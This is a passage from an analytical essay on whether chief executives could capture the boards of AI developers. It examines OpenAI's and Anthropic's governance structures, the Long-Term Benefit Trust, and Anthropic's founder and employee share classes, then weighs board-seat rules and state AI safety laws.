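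The pressures that defeated the old board have changed less than the rules. Employees can still leave, and a prospective stock market listing gives them and the investors even more to lose from a sudden dismissal. Six directors would have to agree in confidence, up from four in 2023. However, Axios reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had grown less close, so Microsoft might not offer the whole staff jobs again. Directors also have firmer legal grounds for refusing to resign than Toner had when a company lawyer told her to, because OpenAI has now agreed in writing that the Foundation's directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public.

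A dispute about safety alone would probably not win six votes. Kolter and Christiano are the only directors who specialise in AI safety, and they would have to persuade four people who are also responsible for OpenAI Group's business. Clear proof that a chief executive had deceived the board about something serious might win six votes, since bankers and lawyers care about that as well.

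## Could Anthropic's leaders gain control of a board that a trust elects?

Anthropic's leaders cannot gain control of its board by votes alone. Under the structure the company designed for its stock market listing, its seven co-founders choose three of the seven directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) chooses the other four. But the trust's directors have a majority of only one. If one of their seats is empty, or one of them sides with the founders' three, the trust's remaining directors cannot dismiss the chief executive. The founders could not keep that advantage for long unless the trust allowed it, because the trustees can fill the seat or replace the director.

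### How the trust works

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The LTBT is a purpose trust, so its trustees serve a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. They must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and considers the people its conduct affects. The trust has five voting trustees, and a Delaware trust institution serves as an additional trustee with narrow administrative duties that keep the trust under Delaware law.

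Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Since then, the serving trustees have elected new ones. Trustees serve one-year terms, so they need their colleagues' support each year to stay. When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) stressed that trustees own none of its stock and are independent of its management and investors.

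The trust is therefore a small self-perpetuating body. If a simple majority decides, three of the five trustees can choose every new trustee, decline to renew the other two, and elect most of Anthropic's directors. The main difference from the OpenAI Foundation is that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has no vote in the trust.

The trust holds a single share of Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove the "Class T directors", who make up a majority of the authorised board. The share has no expiry date, carries no right to profits and gives the trust no vote on ordinary stockholder matters.

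Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust can stop company decisions. Morley and colleagues describe a weaker right, to advance notice of certain major actions. With enough notice, the trustees could ask their directors to vote against an action, and could replace directors who refused.

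Anthropic introduced the trust's power in stages. At first the trust could elect one of five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. The board has since grown to seven, so a majority is now four. The trust reached that number on 14 April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Its other three directors were Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent; Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

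### The empty seat

Kreps resigned in May, so the directors elected by the trust had an actual majority for only a few weeks. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) used the company's charter to work out who had elected each remaining director.

| Elected by | Directors after Kreps left |
|---|---|
| The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one empty seat |
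| Common stockholders | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| Investors with voting preferred stock | Yasmin Razavi |

According to loops, the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. If Daniela Amodei and Razavi had voted with Dario Amodei against the trust's three directors, his tie-breaking vote would have given him a four-to-three win.

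To control the board, Anthropic's chief executive would have needed Razavi's vote, and she owed her seat to investors, not to him. It would be wrong to count her as his ally without knowing how she votes. The three directors elected by the trust may also vote differently from one another.

Amodei could not have used a tie like this to put an ally in the empty seat, because under Delaware's default rule only the trust and its remaining directors could fill it. Any advantage would have ended when a fourth trust-elected director joined. But a temporary majority could still have made decisions that are hard to reverse, such as releasing a model.

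Amodei could not have used the tie-break to save his own job, because he would have had an obvious conflict of interest. He would hardly have needed it, since three votes out of six would have fallen short of the majority required to dismiss him. If he had stayed away from the meeting, however, three of the other five directors could have dismissed him.

The seat was still empty on 7 October, according to loops, and there is no public sign that the trust has filled it since. There is also no sign that a vote tied during those months, although the board had large decisions to make. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Anthropic filed a confidential draft of its prospectus in June. Anthropic also amended its charter in September.

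Anthropic had begun marketing its shares to investors by 10 November, according to its *Announcements*. It is unclear whether the charter written for the listing keeps the tie-break. The tie-break would matter more in that charter than in the old one, because the listing removes the investors' seat.

### What the founders gain from the listing

Just before the listing is complete, Anthropic issues the single Class F share to Founder LLC, a company whose only initial members are the seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1% of the general vote, which Anthropic cannot dilute by selling more stock. It also carries a vote on every director the trust does not elect, so the founders take over the choice that preferred investors made when they elected Razavi.

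The people the board oversees will therefore openly choose three of its seven members. This isn't board capture as long as the trust chooses the other four independently, but it makes each of those four more important.

| Trust-elected directors in office | Founder-elected directors in office | Result if each group votes together |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | The trust's directors win |
| 3 | 3 | A tie, which the chief executive wins if the old rule survives |
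| 2 | 3 | The founders' directors win |

Even on a full board, the founders' directors need only one vote from the trust's Class T directors to win. A Class T director who always sided with them would give them a majority until the trustees noticed and chose someone else.

However, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, can't decide the founders' vote alone. Lichtenberg explains that a majority of the founders must agree on how to vote the Class F share. If they can't, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. With all seven founders in the company, Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, need two of the other five to form a majority. Four other founders could also vote him off the board, though only the board could dismiss him as chief executive.

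His position would get stronger if other founders left. With five members remaining, three make a majority, so the Amodeis would need just one more vote. If four founders left and three members remained, the two of them could direct the share by themselves, though there is no sign that anyone plans this. Class F lapses once fewer than three founders have been members for 90 days.

The founders can keep these votes after giving away most of their wealth. Each holds about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a public benefit fund, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. The seven founders therefore own about 10% of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. They would then own about 2% of the company but still hold 50.1% of the general vote.

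Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Dario Amodei can also vote the shares of two charities, which irrevocably gave him that right in contracts that Anthropic published with its prospectus. These votes make little difference while the founders agree, since Class F already decides the result. If the founders could not agree and the charities' shares were Class A, the votes would help determine how Class F voted.

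#### The employees' share

Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E stock, which gives them no right to profits and lets them vote only on limited matters. According to Popular AI, the trust and Founder LLC together elect every director, so employees with Class E stock elect none. Rijo reports that employees lose this stock if they join a competitor.

Class E gives Anthropic's staff a vote on a narrow range of matters, which they would lose if they quit, as OpenAI's employees threatened to do in 2023. Employees also depend on management for their jobs, so they may not be a strong check on the chief executive even on those matters.

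#### After the founders

Once Class F lapses, the board will split into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* This staggered board would slow a hostile investor, but it would also protect the last directors the founders chose. Some of those directors could stay for years after the founders had lost their majority. The staggered board should hinder the trustees less than it hinders other stockholders, because the trust can remove its own directors.

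#### The nominating committee

Anthropic applied to list on Nasdaq, which requires independent directors to handle board nominations. Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group can elect most of the board. KSL reports that the trust's power qualifies Anthropic for the exemption, and that the company uses it to put Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board, on the nominating committee.

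At an ordinary company, having the chief executive's sister on the nominating committee would be a clear warning sign, because she may have an effect similar to the one Shivdasani and Yermack found when chief executives themselves serve on it. The committee has less power at Anthropic, because the trustees elect four directors and the founders already control the other three elections. Her seat would matter much more if the trustees chose from a shortlist drawn up by the committee.

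The rest of the committee structure is more favourable to the trust. Both members of the safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Liddell, are directors the trust elected, and Hastings is the lead independent director.

### Ways around the trust

The founders cannot elect a majority of the board, so their influence over the board as a whole depends on what happens to the trust. The table shows what the known rules allow.

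| Route | What the rules allow | Whose agreement it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Influence over trustees | The trustees must consult the chief executive and the directors about new trustees | The serving trustees make the choice |
| An empty Class T seat | The founders' directors gain relative strength but cannot fill it | Nobody's, while the trust leaves it empty |
| A change to the trust | The trustees and stockholders can amend its terms together, or a large enough supermajority of stockholders can act alone | Trustees and stockholders, or stockholders only |
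| Control of information | The company can refuse some of the trustees' requests | Management's, within the agreed exceptions |

#### Influence over trustees

The duty to consult lets the chief executive give his views on new trustees but not veto them. His influence therefore depends on how much the trustees defer to him. If they accepted every name he suggested, he would effectively choose the people who choose most of his board, without any change to the rules. The trust would remain independent if the trustees listened to him but made up their own minds. Outsiders couldn't tell from the announcements which was happening, because they would be the same in both cases.

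Only one of the original trustees, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, still serves. The other current trustees are Bernanke; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. One seat is vacant. All four have reputations that don't depend on Anthropic, which should make them harder to pressure.

None of the four trustees made a career in AI safety, although Anthropic lists it first among the fields of expertise it intends trustees to have. Paul Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was one of the original five. Without a safety specialist like him, the trustees may find it harder to judge whether a director is asking the right questions about a dangerous model.

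Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court judge, joined the trust in January 2026, when Anthropic (2026) described it as an independent body. Kahn reports that he left seven months later to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected anything he did as a trustee. But his move shows that financial independence has limits, because a trustee who owns no stock may still hope for a senior job that management can offer.

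#### Delay in filling seats

The trust left Kreps's seat empty for at least four months. It also had only three of its five trustees between Cuéllar's departure in August and Stubbs's appointment in October, so two people may have been enough to elect a director. The trust now has four trustees, who could split evenly and leave a seat empty.

An appointment can be delayed without anyone obstructing it. Anthropic's board took a year to find the first trustees, and good candidates for director may have business ties that rule them out. Loops presumes that Kreps left over a conflict of interest. Still, the chief executive benefits from an empty Class T seat whatever the reason for it, and the trustees can end that benefit only by filling the seat.

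#### Changing the trust

According to Morley and colleagues, the original design let the trustees and the company's directors agree to a major change until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. That option should now have expired, but the trustees can still agree to a change with the stockholders. As a failsafe, a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders can also amend the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rises over time.

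Class F makes both remaining options easier for the founders. If an ordinary majority of the general vote is enough when the trustees agree, the founders can supply that majority themselves, so four founders and three trustees could weaken the trust without persuading any other stockholder.

The failsafe requires much more. Under an earlier charter, quoted in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, stockholders could meet the threshold with 85% of the general vote. They could also meet it by combining a large majority of the founders' stock with half of the Series A preferred stock (issued in an early funding round) and 75% of the other voting preferred stock. AI Lab Watch's post of the same title adds that changing the charter's provisions on the trust also required the votes of 75% of the board. On a full board of seven, that would be six directors, including at least three of the four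 elected by the trust.

These numbers have probably changed, since preferred stock usually becomes common stock when a company lists. But if the 85% threshold still applied and Class F counted towards it, the founders would begin with 50.1% and need another 34.9 points, or about 70% of the Class A vote. Investors could reach at most 49.9% without the founders. Class F would then protect the trust from investors but make it easier for the founders to override the trust.

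Taking away the Class T share itself appears to be harder. According to loops, nobody could convert it into ordinary stock under the September 2026 charter without the trust's consent. If stockholders can still override the trustees, that power must therefore be in the trust agreement. Rijo reports that Anthropic filed that agreement and the founders' agreement with its prospectus, so outsiders can now check the terms.

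The prospectus also covers the possibility that Class T might end or pass to someone who does not share Anthropic's mission. KSL reports that the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. Those provisions leave directors wide discretion, so they would not be a substitute for a trust that was willing to remove directors.

#### Dependence on management for information

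Trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose. The company can refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding an expense that clearly exceeds the benefit to the trust. It must also notify the trust before some events. Loops mentions the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the sale of a majority of the shares.

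These rights help only trustees who know what to ask for. The people who run Anthropic also run most of its safety tests, so they are likely to learn of a problem before the trustees do. The directors the trust elects can learn more by inspecting the company's records, but they too depend on what staff measure and write down.

The company's annual account of its own progress has the same weakness. In its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic assesses itself against five goals, the first of which is to solve the technical problems of AI safety. The trust adds about two pages of commentary at the end. The trustees can use it to disagree in public, but management defines success and collects the evidence.

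### Protection from investors and from founders

Morley and colleagues argue that the close links between the trust and the company are a strength. Anthropic's founders believed that it could lead on safety only if it also succeeded commercially, so its lawyers designed the trust so that trustees would be independent but work closely with management. One-year terms make the trustees answer to one another, and the supermajority failsafe gives investors some protection from trustees who misuse their power. The lawyers call the arrangement "a kind of modest experiment".

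Berger and Simmerman are not neutral, because they are partners at Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that advises Anthropic on its listing. Their argument is strongest on why investors should put money into a company when people with no financial stake in it choose most of the directors. It is weaker on board capture, because regular consultation with the chief executive helps cooperation but also gives him a chance to shape the body that is supposed to be independent of him.

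Critics have long complained about the secrecy around the trust. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust Is Powerless* warned that the unpublished trust agreement might leave the trustees with little power, even if nobody intended this. It also cited OpenAI as a reason not to assume that formal power matches power in practice. Bilanz still called the trust opaque on 22 October 2026.

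Anthropic published the agreement four days later, which weakens that complaint considerably. But readers still can't tell from the agreement who suggested a trustee or director, whether the trustees have ever rejected a name that the chief executive favoured, or why Kreps's seat stayed empty. The criticism of slow appointments remains stronger than the one about secrecy, as does the concern about the founders, who elect more directors under the new structure than before.

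The structure limits investors' voting power much more thoroughly. Public stockholders can never have more than 49.9% of the general vote. Amazon and Google hold Class N stock, which normally has no vote. The investors who used to elect one director lose that right to the founders.

Investors can still apply financial pressure. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. If the board delayed an important model for safety reasons, Anthropic might miss a target and lose money it needed for chips. That risk could affect the board's vote even if the chief executive controlled none of the directors.

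The trust would face its hardest test if its four directors wanted to dismiss Dario Amodei. On a full board of seven, they would have enough votes if they all voted together and the charter did not require a larger majority. According to loops, an earlier charter required certain decisions, listed in a separate agreement, to be approved by either the preferred investors' director or 61% of the board. Reaching 61% would have taken five votes, so the trust's four directors could not have made those decisions alone. The September charter no longer contained this rule.

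If the board dismissed Amodei as chief executive, he would keep his seat unless the founders removed him. He and the other founders could also encourage employees to leave. But Anthropic's directors would have one protection that OpenAI's lacked in 2023. If they resigned under pressure, the trustees could replace them with people who shared their view, so anyone trying to reverse the dismissal would also have to win over the trustees.

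If the trustees became too deferential, few people could take them to court. Morley and colleagues write that the trust agreement lets the company enforce the trust, along with groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. They do not mention employees or the public. So a complaint that the trustees were protecting the chief executive would probably have to come from the company he runs or from investors, who may be content with him as long as Anthropic makes money.

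## Which rules make capture harder, and what do they cost?

Rules about board seats can slow down a chief executive who wants to control the board. But no rule can stop a director who opposes the chief executive from resigning, so rules about who fills an empty seat usually protect a board better than rules about removal. Most rules about board seats also make it harder for the board to act quickly or remove a bad director.

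The evenly split board of six, with three allies of the chief executive and three opponents, shows what each rule would change.

### Making directors harder to remove

Requiring two thirds of the votes to remove a director changes nothing on this six-member board, because a majority is already four votes. On the OpenAI Foundation's board of eleven, the same rule would raise the requirement from six votes to eight.

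Barring the targeted director from voting can help the allies, even though it seems fair. If only the other five directors vote, the three allies are a majority and no longer need an opponent's vote. Under a two-thirds rule they would still need one, because the rule would require four of the five votes.

Requiring five of the six votes to remove a director would be a real obstacle to capture, because the chief executive's allies could not vote out the last two opponents even if they held four seats. But the rule would also let any two directors protect each other. If two of them hid a failed safety test from the board, the other four could not remove them.

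A board can also allow removal only for cause, such as serious misconduct. This protects a director who has merely annoyed colleagues, as Helen Toner did with her paper. *How to design an AI ethics board*, by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, recommends that removal require both a special majority and a special reason, and that members never lose their seats over the substance of their decisions. The paper is about ethics boards, most of which only advise a company. The rule also protects lazy or incompetent directors, who do more damage on a board that hires and dismisses the chief executive, because they still have a full vote.

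Someone other than the four directors who want a colleague gone must also judge whether the cause is real. Otherwise, those directors need only find an excuse. A court would be more independent but could take months.

The ice cream company Ben & Jerry's shows another weakness. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed that independent directors who chose their own successors would protect the brand's social mission. By January 2026, six of the eight directors had left. Three of them, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal, left because of retroactive nine-year term limits, according to Bloomberg's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

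Ben & Jerry's co-founder Ben Cohen accuses the brand's new owner, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, of gutting the board. *‘They ain’t got no soul’* (Birchall, 2026) reports Magnum's reply that the term limit applies across its business, and that three independent directors made themselves ineligible by refusing to sign its code of business integrity. Former independent directors sued, but in August a federal judge dismissed seven of their ten claims, according to *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit* (Mishra, 2026). Part of a claim about governance survives.

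A rule against removal without cause would have done little to help these directors, because the new conditions determined who could serve. Any protection therefore also has to cover changes to terms and eligibility, and restrict its own repeal. Under OpenAI's 2016 bylaws, for example, a majority of the directors could have repealed a protective bylaw as easily as they could remove a colleague.

#### Notice and published reasons

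Advance notice prevents an overnight removal or a surprise vote while an opponent is away, though a removal still takes the same number of votes. It also gives directors time to check claims about what their colleagues said. If Altman did tell Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave, a written notice to the whole board would have given McCauley the chance to deny it.

The notice should state the meeting's purpose, which OpenAI's 2016 bylaws did not require. Meta's Oversight Board does require this, along with eight weeks' notice for in-person meetings and normally at least two days' notice for remote ones.

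But notice also warns a chief executive whom the board has good reason to dismiss. Sutskever kept his plan secret because he expected Altman to stop it. A board could require notice for removing directors but not for dismissing the chief executive. A chief executive with a board seat would then lose the job immediately but keep a vote during the notice period, and could use that time to rally staff and investors.

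Requiring the board to publish its reasons would make it riskier to use a pretext. If departing directors could also publish a statement, the rule would be one of the few checks on pressure to resign. But publishing honest reasons can expose witnesses, as it would have exposed Mira Murati in 2023, and can lead to lawsuits. Directors who worry about this may publish a statement too bland to explain anything.

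#### A regulator's consent

A rule could also require a company to get a regulator's consent before removing a director responsible for safety. Four votes on the board of six would then not be enough to remove that director, however those votes were obtained. OpenAI's agreement with California does not give the attorney general this veto.

Requiring the regulator's consent to remove a director would slow the removal even when the case for it was obvious, and it would give directors a reason to please the regulator. A government that wanted faster AI development could approve the removal of the most cautious director. The chief executive's allies could still press that director to resign, or move the director's work to another committee.

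The Nutrisystem ruling suggests that a Delaware stock company could not create such a veto in its bylaws, so the veto would probably require a new statute.

### Filling the empty seat

When one of the three opponents leaves, the allies have a three-to-two majority and can fill the seat under an ordinary majority rule. A two-thirds rule for appointments can stop them, but how well it works depends on whether the threshold is two-thirds of the directors in office or of all six seats.

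| Directors left | Allies–opponents | Votes needed: majority | Two thirds of those in office | Two thirds of all six seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3–2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3–1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3–0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If the rule counts only directors in office, the allies cannot appoint anyone on their own after one departure, but they can appoint whomever they like after a second. Counting all six seats prevents this. But if only three directors remain, they cannot reach the four votes needed to appoint anyone, even if they all agree.

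Under either version, the allies still have three of the five votes for ordinary business, so they can approve products and fill committees, and the two opponents cannot dismiss the chief executive. The allies may therefore be content to leave the seat empty. *How to design an AI ethics board* warns more generally that requiring a very high majority or quorum can bias a board towards inaction.

#### A deadline and an outside appointer

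The board could have 90 days to fill a vacant seat, after which an outsider would choose someone. The chief executive's allies would then gain less by forcing an opponent out, because they couldn't count on filling the seat with another ally or keeping it empty.

The rule works best if neither side can predict the outsider's choice, because both then have a reason to compromise. If the allies expect a friendly choice, they can get it by rejecting every candidate for 90 days. They would also have a majority during that time, so the board would need to bar changes to its committees and bylaws until it was full again.

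An outside body, such as a court, a university or a trust, could appoint directors. The chief executive might then try to win over that body instead of another director. How well this rule works depends largely on who chose the appointer. Meta, for example, appointed the trustees who appoint the members of its Oversight Board.

Schuett and his co-authors suggest that a company could let its ethics board appoint one or more of the company's directors. They also think an ethics board is more independent if it chooses its own new members, since the company could otherwise change the ethics board's direction over time. But the ethics board would then be self-perpetuating, so that problem would remain, though one step further from the chief executive.

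Anthropic already has an outside appointer, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which left a board seat empty for at least four months. An outside appointer therefore also needs a deadline for filling seats. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

A short deadline can also produce a poor choice. Google closed its AI ethics council a week after announcing it, because people objected to some of its members. A one-year term for anyone the outsider appoints would limit the damage from a mistake, but it would give that director a reason to please whoever decides whether to reappoint them.

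#### Keeping the chief executive out

Suppose the chief executive is one of the three allies and may not vote on board seats. After an opponent leaves, the remaining voting directors split two against two, and the allies cannot fill the seat.

The same rule also changes the balance before anyone leaves, because excluding the chief executive leaves three opponents against two allies. If a majority of those voting is enough, the opponents can remove an ally, choose the replacement and build a lasting majority. The board could prevent this by still requiring four votes, a majority of all six directors, but then an evenly split board couldn't change its membership.

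Barring the chief executive only from making nominations is a much weaker rule. An ally can propose the same names, and chief executives at listed companies kept suggesting candidates after the stock exchanges required independent nominating committees. The rule may also deprive the board of useful advice, because the chief executive may know which skills it lacks. The board could accept written suggestions from the chief executive and publish who first proposed each new director.

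Taking away a chief executive's casting vote prevents a takeover by tie-break, but the tie itself still protects the chief executive's job.

### Staggered terms

On a board of six with three-year terms, two seats could come up for election each year. These staggered terms offer no protection if directors can vote one another out, because four allies of the chief executive can remove an opponent at any time. If the board can remove directors only for cause, the allies may have to wait almost three years for an opponent's term to end. But this rule protects a captured board just as well, so it would benefit a chief executive who already has four allies.

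Research on staggered boards is mostly about their effects on stockholders. In *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards*, Lucian Bebchuk, John Coates and Guhan Subramanian (2002) studied hostile takeover bids from 1996 to 2000. They found that an effective staggered board raised the average target's chance of staying independent from 34% to 61%, and estimated that it reduced returns to the target's stockholders by 8% to 10%.

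That result covers only companies that received a hostile bid. *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe, 2017) followed companies as they adopted or dropped staggered boards and found no evidence that these boards lowered a company's value. Staggered boards were linked to higher value at companies engaged in innovation, perhaps because directors with secure seats can commit to long projects. *Settling the Staggered Board Debate* (Yakov Amihud, Markus Schmid and Steven Davidoff Solomon, 2018) concluded that the effect on value varies by company and is not significant overall.

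All three studies cover boards that stockholders elect, and measure success by stockholders' gains. They provide good evidence that staggered terms delay a change of control, which an AI developer might want in order to protect its mission. But on a self-perpetuating board, the delay affects only the other directors, because no outside voters can replace anyone.

### When nobody can remove the overseers

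Many of these rules protect directors from the chief executive by protecting them from everyone. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, argue that this is dangerous. They call such directors "agents without principals", because nobody can replace them and no incentive ties them to their mission. Critics usually worry that these directors will give in to investors and do too little, but Fried and Reiter think they may also do too much, harming both investors and their own cause.

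Their main example is again Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors had power over its social mission while Unilever controlled operations and finances. The two sides settled their disagreements privately for about 20 years. Then, in July 2021, the directors announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licence.

Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute that followed, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022, Unilever gave the Israeli licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, an outcome that Ben & Jerry's directors had tried to prevent but helped to bring about.

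Fried and Reiter count OpenAI's dismissal of Altman as the second such failure, because it endangered investors and because many of the company's most safety-minded researchers later left to start possible competitors. They consider Anthropic's failsafe, which lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders override the trust, a sensible response, though they accept that it makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

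Two cases are limited evidence, and both also support a different conclusion, that the directors had too little practical power. Unilever could work around the directors of Ben & Jerry's, and OpenAI's staff could leave for Microsoft, so the directors failed partly because other people could undo their decisions. Fried also served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the disputes.

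The argument is still a good reason not to make directors impossible to remove. An outside body could have the power to remove them for serious failure, as long as the chief executive could not choose its members.

### What seat rules cannot supply

A director with a secure seat may still know only what management chooses to report. Schuett and his co-authors note that a company can withhold information, deliver it late or bury it in a long document. They expect the most objective information to come from internal auditors and outside reviewers, and advise boards to compare several sources. Directors therefore need the right to commission their own tests and question staff without the chief executive present.

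They also need people to do the work. The Policing Project, an outside group, researched and drafted reports for the ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers. Even so, Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned and made their objection public, but their departure effectively ended the board. Axon later set up another board that gives feedback on a limited number of products.

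Whoever pays for an oversight body can pressure it. Meta gave the trust behind its Oversight Board several years of funding in advance, and the board had an annual budget of $20 million. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a separate charity, was more exposed to pressure from its funder. According to Birchall, it announced in July 2026 that it would close by the end of the year because Magnum had cut its funding. Magnum called the foundation's account a "mischaracterization of events". An endowment would offer better protection, but its trustees could ignore justified complaints about how they spent it.

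A board with the power to dismiss its chief executive also needs a successor who is ready and willing to serve, which OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023. A board could choose a possible successor every year, so that the choice wouldn't suggest it planned to dismiss anyone. But this creates a rival inside the company, and a chief executive who knows who it is can try to win that person over or push them out.

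No bylaw can make employees stay. Fried and Reiter cite a *Harvard Law Review* note that calls employees paid in stock "superstakeholders", who are likely to care more about profit than about the mission. A developer could reduce the risk of a mass departure by protecting employees' stock during a change of leadership. It could also ask large investors to agree in advance not to hire its staff as a group for some months. Investors may refuse or demand better terms in return, and employees could still leave for a company that had made no such promise. Many of them might be right to leave if the board had made a serious mistake.

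### Proposals for outside regulation

Some people who have studied or served on these boards think private rules will never be enough. Toner and McCauley (2024) argued in *AI Firms Mustn’t Govern Themselves, Say Ex-Members of OpenAI’s Board* that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. They wanted governments to start building effective regulation, according to Best of AI's summary.

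Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, then on OpenAI's board, replied that they did "not accept the claims" about events at the company, and pointed to the outside review they had commissioned. *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks* reproduces part of their reply. According to Business Insider, they added that the board was taking "commensurate steps to ensure safety and security". Toner and McCauley's broader argument does not depend on who was right about the events of 2023, because even a flawless review of Altman's dismissal could not show that a later board would resist commercial pressure.

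Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, reached a similar conclusion in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023). He accepted that good corporate governance can help for a while, but wrote that it "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks" (quoted in Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance*, 2023). He argued that if AI became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a board to intervene.

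Fried and Reiter are less confident that governments can keep up with the technology, and they see some value in overseers inside companies. But they point out that restraint at one or two companies achieves little if competitors take the opportunities those companies give up. Unlike a company's bylaws, regulation can bind all of them.

### What the state laws add

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws covering the largest AI developers. These laws mainly affect what directors and the public can find out, and have little effect on who the directors are.

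The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has no rule on who sits on a developer's board. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework that includes a description of their "internal governance practices". A developer could meet this requirement by describing a committee made up entirely of the chief executive's allies.

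The law does more to give directors information that the chief executive didn't write. Employees who work on the most serious risks must have an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers, and directors and officers must receive these reports at least every three months. If a report accuses the chief executive of wrongdoing, the company need not share it with the chief executive.

The duty covers only the developer's own officers and directors. Anthropic's trustees are neither, so they would have to request the reports or learn of them from directors. The same may be true of OpenAI Foundation board members who do not sit on OpenAI Group's board, though the chair of the Safety and Security Committee should receive the same information as the company's directors.

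New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish a similar framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. The Act's transparency and reporting duties do not specify who may be a director either.

New York also requires a disclosure statement, but it covers owners instead of directors. According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a private company must name everyone with a stake of at least 5%, while a publicly traded company must name only those with at least 50%. Anthropic went public in November 2026. Its founders' share of the votes is much larger than their share of the company, and the provision doesn't specify whether voting power counts as an ownership interest. If voting power doesn't count,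 Anthropic may not have to name them.

Illinois goes furthest on independent checks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the state's law, SB 315, requires large developers to have an outside auditor examine their compliance every year from 2028, and sets requirements for the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest. The other main duties that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes are publishing safety practices, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, but none of these duties gives the state a say over board seats.

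An audit can give directors evidence prepared by someone other than management. But a compliance audit may reveal little about whether the company's safety rules are strict enough, and a yearly audit may come too late to affect a particular release.

The California and New York laws could still help enforce a company's own rules about seats, because both require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a developer's framework promised that a committee with an independent majority would review every major release, breaking that promise could lead to a fine. The developer could change the framework, but it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A rule requiring companies to publish the reasons for a director's removal could also copy how these laws treat sensitive details. Companies may redact them if they explain the redactions and keep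 the full text for five years.

The fines are modest for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state can sue to collect them, so a director who lost a seat in breach of the framework would have to persuade an attorney general to act.
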